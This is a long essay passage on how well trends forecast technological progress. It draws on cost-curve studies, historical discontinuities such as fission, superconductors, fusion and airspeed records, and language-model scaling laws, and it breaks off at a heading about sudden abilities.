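Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *w* sets how fast cost falls. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so if the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

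Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but forecasters also use a general version in which the cost of any technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost = a × e^(−r × years)

If r is 0.10, cost falls by about 10% a year and halves roughly every seven years.

Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls as cumulative output grows, while under Moore's law it falls at a steady rate over time, even if nobody buys the product. But Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws make the same predictions whenever cumulative output grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative output grows by 30% a year while cost falls by 10% a year. The steady annual fall in cost fits Moore's law. It also fits Wright's law, because output doubles every 2.6 years and cost falls by 24% with each doubling.

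Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data available by some past date and comparing its forecasts with the later figures. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did nearly as well because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and reports that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction.

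These data therefore can't show whether progress depends on time or on effort. To separate the two, researchers would need technologies whose production fell sharply, and Nagy and colleagues had hardly any. Comparing the laws is therefore little help in predicting what will happen to AI if investment stops growing.

A more complicated law, which combined Wright's with Moore's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

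### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price, whereas extending a line fitted to all the past data would put the next price back on the line.

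For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility, the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that will add up between now and the forecast date. The second term comes from misjudging the drift, the yearly rate of change. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to τ, so its square grows with τ². A longer record makes this error smaller.

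In technology cost records, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to h + h²/m, where h is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of years of data. With 20 years of data, this sum is 1.05 for a forecast one year ahead and 15 for one ten years ahead. The squared error is therefore about 14 times larger at ten years, and the ordinary error nearly four times larger. With only five years of data, the sum at ten years would be 30. The second term comes from misjudging the rate of progress, and it is the larger one when the horizon is longer than the record. METR's time-horizon record begins in 2019, so if it behaves like these cost records, misjudging the rate would account for most of the squared error in forecasts for the mid-2030s.

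To forecast a date, a forecaster divides the error in cost by the drift to get the error in years. The table shows the results for four technologies, using the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured and assuming 20 years of data for each.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Volatility (K) | Typical error after ten years | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
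| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 2.5 | 2 |
| DRAM memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | factor of 4.4 | 3 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | factor of 1.8 | 6 |
| Aluminium | 2% | 0.08 | factor of 1.4 | about 15 |

Aluminium's cost is the most predictable, but because it changes slowly, the date when it will reach a given level is the least predictable. An error in the forecast level, like an error in the threshold, shifts the date less when progress is fast, which helps people who forecast AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, so this advantage is smaller than the speeds alone would suggest.

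They tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, usually using only six years of data and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about double the predicted size because shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. Allowing for this makes the errors in the table about a third larger. Costs sometimes broke from their trend permanently, but not often or sharply enough to ruin the forecasts as a group.

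Their practical example is the price of solar panels, which fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013 (a factor of about 2,330 after inflation). From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. These estimates imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a two-thirds chance that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

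Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Someone in the 1960s might well have been certain that nuclear power would get cheaper, but its cost in the United States later rose two- or threefold. The removed technologies weren't necessarily harder to forecast, since a forecaster can extend a flat price too. But the results cover only technologies that turned out to improve, and someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether it will.

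### Trends against experts

Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues compared expert and trend-based forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). The expert forecasts came from structured interviews and surveys. The researchers made the trend-based forecasts with four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, using only data from before the forecast date, and checked both sets against costs in 2019. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one author's institute, the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The observed cost also fell within the models' ranges much more often, partly because the experts' ranges were too narrow.

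The sample was small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. Both the experts and the models overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers suspect that government policy and market changes had sped up the whole energy sector. If so, the forecasts were wrong for the same reason, and averaging them would not have helped.

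Wind experts also underestimated how far costs would fall. In a 2020 survey, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, they expected future costs about 50% lower than experts had predicted five years earlier. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, in *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios for solar, wind and batteries. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to today's, and those for large American solar plants were 30% above the current cost. Most of the studies had assumed that costs would fall more slowly after 2030.

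Cost forecasts can also be far too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of their actual level. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) found that the main forecasting methods, including trend-based ones, did rather poorly for nuclear power and offshore wind. Forecasts that use Wright's law can also vary with how the learning curve is set up. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible setups gave materially different forecasts, even with the same rate of learning.

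When a technology is too new to have a trend, experts may do better by rating its design than by estimating its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it needs adapting for each customer. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for earlier technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The method can't be used for a technology that depends on an idea nobody has had yet, because experts would have no design to rate.

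### Forecasts of dated events

Studies of forecast events are more relevant to milestones. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that gave a year for a particular technological event. It counted a forecast as successful if it was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at longer ones. Of the nine features tested, only the horizon and the method had a significant effect on accuracy, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones.

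The drop at long horizons is surprising because the rule allows more time for distant events. If random variation in the trend were the only source of error, long-range forecasts should pass more often than short-range ones. With the figures for solar panels and 20 years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a forecast of when the price will reach a given level about a 31% chance of passing at five years and 47% at twenty. Fye and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so something other than random variation must have made the long-range forecasts fail more often. The most likely explanation is that many of the events depended on more than one trend or never happened.

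Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, had already studied past forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that she found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. She also warned against forecasts that lack a date, a metric or an event anyone can check. The two studies share an author and an approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

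Forecast accuracy also varies by field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists judged the list and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. About 80% of those in computers and communication had, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright argues that these forecasts did better because people in 1967 could already see steady trends in the cost and power of computers, and could work out what cheaper computing would make possible.

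For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and had ten senior US Army scientists score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about vehicles, armour and weapons averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at targets in plain view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored only 0.50.

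That 0.76 for military forecasts is not directly comparable with Fye's 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, sold it or used it experimentally by 2020. A technology that arrived in 2001 got full marks, so the average mainly measures whether forecasters were right that technologies would exist, not when they would arrive. Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats, left out statements too vague to judge, and did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast. They consider this last omission the most serious limitation of their study.

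*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) examines the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and finds that the picks had a poor record. The paper suggests that the editors probably paid too much attention to scientific advances. It recommends looking for components, such as chips and lasers, that have been improving rapidly for years, and asking what they will soon make affordable. Albright's panel had found that this kind of reasoning worked well for computing.

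### Steady averages made of sudden advances

A technology trend can be reliable over decades even when the next advance is almost impossible to time. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 properties, such as the speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the best 1% of products and identified the years in which it rose by more than about 26%. These advances came in 63 bursts, 49 of which lasted one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. That figure exaggerates how uneven progress is, because starting each period with an advance favours the first year, but the short bursts also suggest that progress is uneven.

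The researchers then tried to predict which of 204 properties would advance in a given year. One model used only the property's own history. Another added 20 facts about the market, such as how many manufacturers were competing, and did worse in 15 of 19 test years. Even the simpler model's probabilities were of little use. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances occurred in about 11% of cases, and always forecasting 11% would have scored 0.0975. That forecast would have required knowing the overall frequency in advance, but not which properties were more likely to advance.

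### From falling costs to first achievements

The cost studies tested trends under favourable conditions. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, but few people keep such figures for a product that fails. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test, 39 are chemicals and metals, only four are computer hardware or electronics, and none is software. Both studies' results are good evidence that progress in established industries tends to continue at a similar rate, but AI differs from most of these industries.

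A cost record also starts only after somebody has something to sell. Theodore Wright could study the cost of aeroplanes in 1936 because other people had learned to fly three decades earlier. Before 1903 the cumulative output of working aeroplanes was zero, so his law could not have predicted when the first would appear. A forecaster at that time could have extended the trend in engines, as Chanute nearly did, but would have had to guess how long the problem of balance would take to solve. The error formula applies to the engine trend but not to that guess.

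Some milestones consist only of reaching a certain cost. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival source of power that costs a third as much as solar panels did in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If the cost of panels fell 10% a year, they would match the rival in about 11 years. People who believe that trends predict milestones can fairly cite the cost studies for cases like this one, where the threshold is known and nothing else has to happen. The studies also support their view that a simple trend is a better starting point than an expert's hunch, as long as the forecast includes a range that reflects its uncertainty.

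People who think AI lacks an essential theory can reply that the success of Nagy's forecasts isn't evidence against their view, because manufacturers already knew how to make all 62 products. But they can't use the failed forecasts to support their view, since neither Fye nor Albright sorted the failures by cause. An innovation can miss its date because it is too expensive or because nobody wants it.

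The electronic components fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view that progress can be steady overall while particular advances remain unpredictable. Kahn and Wiener's record in computing is harder to explain on that view. In 1967 the two futurists made specific predictions about what computers and communications would do, and most came true. But they allowed 33 years for all of them, and people preparing for an AI milestone usually need a narrower range.

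## Technologies that jumped ahead of their trend or stalled

The cost studies mostly covered technologies that improved at a steady pace. Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, instead collected examples of discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate. They wanted the examples to help them judge whether AI might suddenly leap ahead.

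AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues went on expanding for years, measures the size of a discontinuity in years:

size = (new level − last level) / yearly gain so far − years since the last level

Suppose a metric was rising by 2 units a year and had reached 600 five years ago, and a new machine now raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers compare proportional growth instead of growth in units.

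Researchers studied 38 trends and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them. Many of these trends were so irregular that a point far off the line was not very surprising. Only ten events put a metric at least a century ahead of a trend the researchers judged to be clear.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
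| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
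| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps came more from a decision to spend money than from a discovery. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but had not been worth building. A forecaster who understood the engineering perfectly still could not have predicted from it when somebody would want such a gun.

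### How common discontinuities are

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large, clear discontinuity. That is far above the rate for technology in general, because the researchers picked cases that looked abrupt. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes about ninety suggestions from the public and colleagues, and Discover reported that the project offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. Even in this sample, the average trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear discontinuity in any given year.

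Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid a bias toward discontinuities by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

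His sample is better than AI Impacts' but his measurements are worse, since he mostly relied on his own impression of an encyclopedia article. One of his 12 big cases was the transistor, including the type that most chips now use. A critic replied that computing per dollar had improved at practically the same rate before and after that type's invention in 1959. He also counted the invention of powered flight, which AI Impacts would not have done. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the project deals separately with anything that goes from zero to one, because every new kind of product does so once. The project would leave out an AI's first proof of a famous theorem for the same reason. These base rates therefore measure how often a metric leaves its trend, and are little help in estimating how often a first achievement takes people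 by surprise.

Two of the 38 trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition, came from AI. Neither showed a jump of ten years' progress. The image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend in 2012, although that trend was only two years long.

Discontinuities often came with a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick check. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a metric leap ahead should expect progress afterwards to be faster than before the leap. A trend break can also matter more than the leap. The printing press did not put European book production clearly ahead of its uneven trend, but it was followed by a fall in production's doubling time from 104 years to 43.

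### Races with an entry requirement

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic. However fast a vehicle is, it can't set that record until it has the range to cross. In 1903 the Wrights' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the best ocean liners reached only around 1909, but it could fly only a very short distance. Aircraft then improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. The first one able to fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

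For missiles, the entry requirement itself sets the speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can only go far by going fast. If it climbs at 45 degrees, and one ignores the air and the curve of the Earth, its average speed over the ground is

average speed = √(gravity × distance / 2)

A missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to travel 1,600 miles. In 1945, the fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across the ocean flew at 288 knots. The first missile to cross the Atlantic would therefore be at least twenty times as fast as the old record, unless aircraft improved enormously first. Grace points out that anyone who followed the progress of rockets could plausibly have seen this coming. Past ocean-crossing speeds didn't indicate the jump, but rocket speeds were rising toward a threshold that was easy to calculate.

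### Fission before and after the theory

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that people who looked for power in the transformation of atoms were talking moonshine. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* says he limited this to "our present knowledge", and that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed with him. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, left out the limitation. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, because firing protons at atoms with an accelerator used far more energy than it released.

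The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls that he was crossing a street when he thought of another method. If an atom of some element absorbed one neutron, split and released two, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

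Szilard knew he needed an element that could sustain a neutron chain reaction, but not whether one existed. He first suspected beryllium, because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium, and later indium, but neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same week, chemists in Berlin were finding that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal. He had understood the principle of the chain reaction better than anyone for five years, but he could not have predicted when the bomb would be built, because that depended on a property of uranium that nobody had yet discovered.

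Even after the discovery, experts were unsure whether a chain reaction was possible. When Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi what Enrico Fermi thought of a chain reaction in uranium, Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he saw only a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. On 3 March 1939, once they had the equipment, Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn took one afternoon to find that splitting uranium released neutrons.

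From then on, a few people could make good forecasts. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that a uranium bomb would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite. Their technical appendix gives a formula for the energy released by a sphere of a given size, and puts a five-kilogram bomb at several thousand tons. The British government's *MAUD report* of 1941, written by a committee that said it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", estimated that 25 pounds of material would yield 1,800 tons. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years.

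The first test came four years later, in July 1945, and released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The forecasters had expected a bomb in half that time, with roughly a tenth of that energy. Those are large errors, but extending the trend in explosives would have given a much worse date. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, an average of one doubling every 500 years. The 1945 bomb, at 4,500 times TNT, was 11 doublings further on, so the trend would have put it after the year 7000.

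AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the leap to the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in nuclei. Physicists knew about this gap decades before they knew how to exploit it, so once they had a method, they could calculate roughly how big the leap would be. The study finds no similar leap in explosive power per dollar. At 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the cost of a conventional bomb's other parts, but a forecaster who tracked this measure might have noticed nothing unusual in 1945.

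### Superconductors, a surprise to the theorists too

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years researchers found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 three physicists explained superconductivity with what became known as BCS theory. Their colleagues took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

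In 1986 two researchers in Switzerland found superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a ceramic, a kind of material that few people would have tried. A year later another group reached 93 kelvin with a related ceramic, YBCO. At the old rate, that gain of about 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years instead of one, so AI Impacts lists it as a jump of 140 years.

Physicists who had a theory of superconductivity were, if anything, worse placed than everyone else to foresee the ceramic superconductors, because they thought they knew where progress had to stop, whereas fission surprised people who lacked the theory. The limit they expected was wrong even for the ordinary superconductors that BCS theory does explain, one of which was found in 2001 to work at 39 kelvin. Physicists still don't agree on why the ceramics work, and Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *What is the maximum critical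 temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, were still trying to establish the ceiling for ordinary superconductors.

The new trend did not last either. After YBCO, the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that pace superconductors would have worked at room temperature by about 2022. Instead, the record at normal pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for 33 years. The blog post *the ceiling* reports that a group in Texas under Paul Chu, one of the discoverers of YBCO, raised it to 151 kelvin in 2026. They squeezed the material that held the old record, cooled it and released the pressure so quickly that its structure stayed compressed. The effect lasts about three days if the sample stays cold. A forecast based on the slow trend in 1985 or the fast one in 1993 would have been badly wrong.

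### Fusion and the last factor of two

Fusion researchers had what the superconductor researchers lacked, a threshold that everyone accepted. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions under which a hot plasma produces more energy than it loses. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, physicists now express the requirement for a self-sustaining reaction as a triple product:

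density × temperature × confinement time ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

The density is in particles per cubic metre, the temperature is in thousands of electronvolts, and the confinement time, which is how long the plasma holds its heat, is in seconds. For example, a plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 170 million degrees (15 thousand electronvolts) would have to hold its heat for two seconds.

From the late 1960s the best results came from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnets. The triple product rose more than ten-thousandfold in under thirty years, doubling about every two years, and physicists often compared it with Moore's law. In 1996 the Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹, half the threshold. At that rate, a tokamak would have reached the threshold by about 1998. More than 25 years later, no tokamak had beaten JT-60U's figure.

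The next doubling of the triple product cost more than earlier ones, although the physics had not changed. Larger plasmas hold their heat longer, so the plan was to cross the threshold with ITER, a machine so large and expensive that a group including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union had to share the cost. Its members signed the agreement in 2006. In 2016 they planned to switch it on in 2025, but by 2024 they had moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of the full fuel mixture to 2039. A forecaster who tracked the cost of each new record machine as well as its triple product would have had some warning.

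Laser fusion, a different method, passed a related milestone first. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to heat and crush a tiny capsule of fuel. Its managers had planned to reach ignition by 2012 but failed. In August 2021 one shot produced eight times as much energy as the best shot from that spring, because the burning fuel had begun to heat itself. In December 2022 the facility got 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and by April 2025 its best shot had produced 8.6 megajoules. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the method is still far from producing net electricity.

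The 1987 discovery of the superconductor YBCO may yet help tokamaks. Manufacturers can now make tape from closely related compounds, and magnets wound from it are strong enough to confine a plasma in a much smaller machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, designed its SPARC tokamak around these magnets. Fusion forecasts made in the 1970s could not have included them because nobody knew the material existed.

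### Aircraft speed after 1903

The airspeed record rose fairly steadily until 1955. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds an average gain of 16 miles an hour each year from the first flights to 1955, a period that spans biplanes, monoplanes and jets. The change from propellers to jets in the 1940s hardly shows in the trend. The record went from 469 miles an hour, set by a German propeller aircraft in April 1939, to 606, set by a British jet in November 1945, a gain of about 21 a year.

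Aerodynamics had told a few engineers in the late 1920s that propellers could not keep this up. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft and also spins, so its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(forward speed² + spinning speed²)

The tips of a propeller three metres wide, turning 25 times a second, circle the hub at 236 metres a second. Because they also move forward with the aircraft, they reach the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second, when the aircraft is flying at 245 metres a second, or roughly 550 miles an hour. The propeller starts to lose efficiency well before that. Aerodynamic theory also suggested that a streamlined aircraft could fly much faster with another form of propulsion. Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930, when propeller aircraft were still breaking records.

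The historian Edward Constant calls this a presumptive anomaly. The existing technology has not failed, but science shows that it will, or that something different would do better. Here the theory came before the need. From it, Whittle could predict what would replace the propeller and roughly at what airspeed, but not when. The Air Ministry showed little interest, and the first jet flew in Germany in August 1939.

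The one discontinuity of more than ten years came later. In March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour. At the earlier rate of 16 miles an hour a year, that gain would have taken 19 years. The aircraft needed no new principle. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes a jet with an afterburner and a triangular wing, which the government had ordered because Britain was far behind in supersonic design. The record also broke from its earlier trend, rising by an average of 129 miles an hour a year between 1955 and 1965, including the jump itself.

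If that had continued from the 2,070 miles an hour of 1965, the record would now be close to 10,000. It actually went up once more, to 2,193 in 1976. The Lockheed SR-71 that set it is still the fastest crewed jet in Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records*. Alexander's explanation, that nobody had enough reason to pay for more, is right as far as it goes, but physics set the price. Air that an aircraft brings to rest against its nose heats up according to

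temperature = outside temperature × (1 + M²/5)

where M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and the temperatures are in kelvin. In the cold air at high altitude this gives about 120°C at twice the speed of sound, which aluminium can just about stand. At the SR-71's speed it gives nearly 400°C, so Lockheed built the aircraft mostly of titanium. At six times the speed of sound it gives about 1,500°C, close to the melting point of steel. And by the 1960s, missiles could already deliver a bomb faster than any aircraft. An engineer in 1965 could have worked out that each further step would cost much more and that the main customer had less need of it.

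### What separates the predictable cases

A known threshold helped in every case where a good forecast was possible. Missile engineers could calculate the speed needed to cross an ocean, and by 1940 Frisch and Peierls could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed. Fusion shows that a forecaster also needs a reason to think people will keep funding improvements in the metric.

Knowing a physical limit helps forecasters when the limit follows from well-tested physics, as it did for propellers and aircraft heating. The supposed 30-kelvin limit on superconductors was an inference about materials that nobody had tried, and forecasters would have done better without it.

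Progress also seems to be smoother when many people are working on exactly the thing being measured. Grace sorted the 38 metrics by type. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while all other metrics averaged 0.7. Few people build ships just to make them large, so one determined person like Brunel could far exceed the trend. Particle accelerators and the capacity of communication cables, which whole professions work to improve, showed no discontinuity of ten years. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements to whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. The comparison is only suggestive, since all 38 metrics came from the same biased sample.

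Disagreement among experts is a poor guide to how close an advance is. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that specialists were usually still arguing about which methods would work right up to the advance, as with the laser, penicillin and the atomic bomb. He gives even odds that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong. But Fermi's 10% estimate for a nuclear chain reaction fits this pattern well, as do the physicists who agreed with Rutherford that atomic power was unrealistic.

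Forecasters can correct a mistake sooner when experiments give results quickly. Once chemists knew which ceramics to try, they could mix and test new ones in days, and they raised the temperature record for superconductivity from about 35 kelvin to 125 in two years. Anyone watching could see within months that the old trend no longer held. Fusion researchers had to build a much larger tokamak to find out whether it would reach breakeven, and thirty years after JT-60U's record they were still waiting for the result.

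## Can training loss predict which abilities a model will have?

AI developers can often predict a model's pretraining loss before they train it, but for most abilities nobody has worked out how low the loss must be. Fusion researchers had almost the opposite problem, because they knew what triple product they needed but couldn't keep it rising.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model gets the words "I really like", and researchers look up the probability it gave to the next word, "chocolate". If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised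 to the power of the loss, is 4.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. In Pachocki's figures, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, which lowered perplexity only from 2.7 to 2.1. But over a typical passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 did.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the resources developers put into training. The usual form is

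loss = E + a × compute^(−b)

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because people could have continued most texts in more than one way. The numbers a and b set how far above E the loss starts and how fast it approaches E. Researchers train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, fit the curve to their losses, and extend it to a larger model.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a version without a floor and found that b was about 0.05. Multiplying compute by ten therefore cuts loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The improvement is slow but very regular, with some of their trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

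Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to separate the effects of size and data. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The table applies their equation to two DeepMind models that used similar amounts of compute.

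| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, did better on almost every test and scored about 68% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. A curve of loss against compute therefore holds only for one training recipe, and a better recipe lowers the whole curve.

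The floor is also uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reanalysed the DeepMind data in 2024, they estimated it at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Like the ceiling of an S-curve, the floor is hard to estimate from measurements taken far from it. This uncertainty hardly affects forecasts for the next model or two.

OpenAI tested this method on GPT-4, a very expensive model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on text from the company's own codebase, and the prediction was accurate. This is stronger evidence of predictability than the chart Pachocki published in 2026, which OpenAI drew after the losses were known and which plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see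 that chart's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods.

### Why smooth loss can hide sudden abilities

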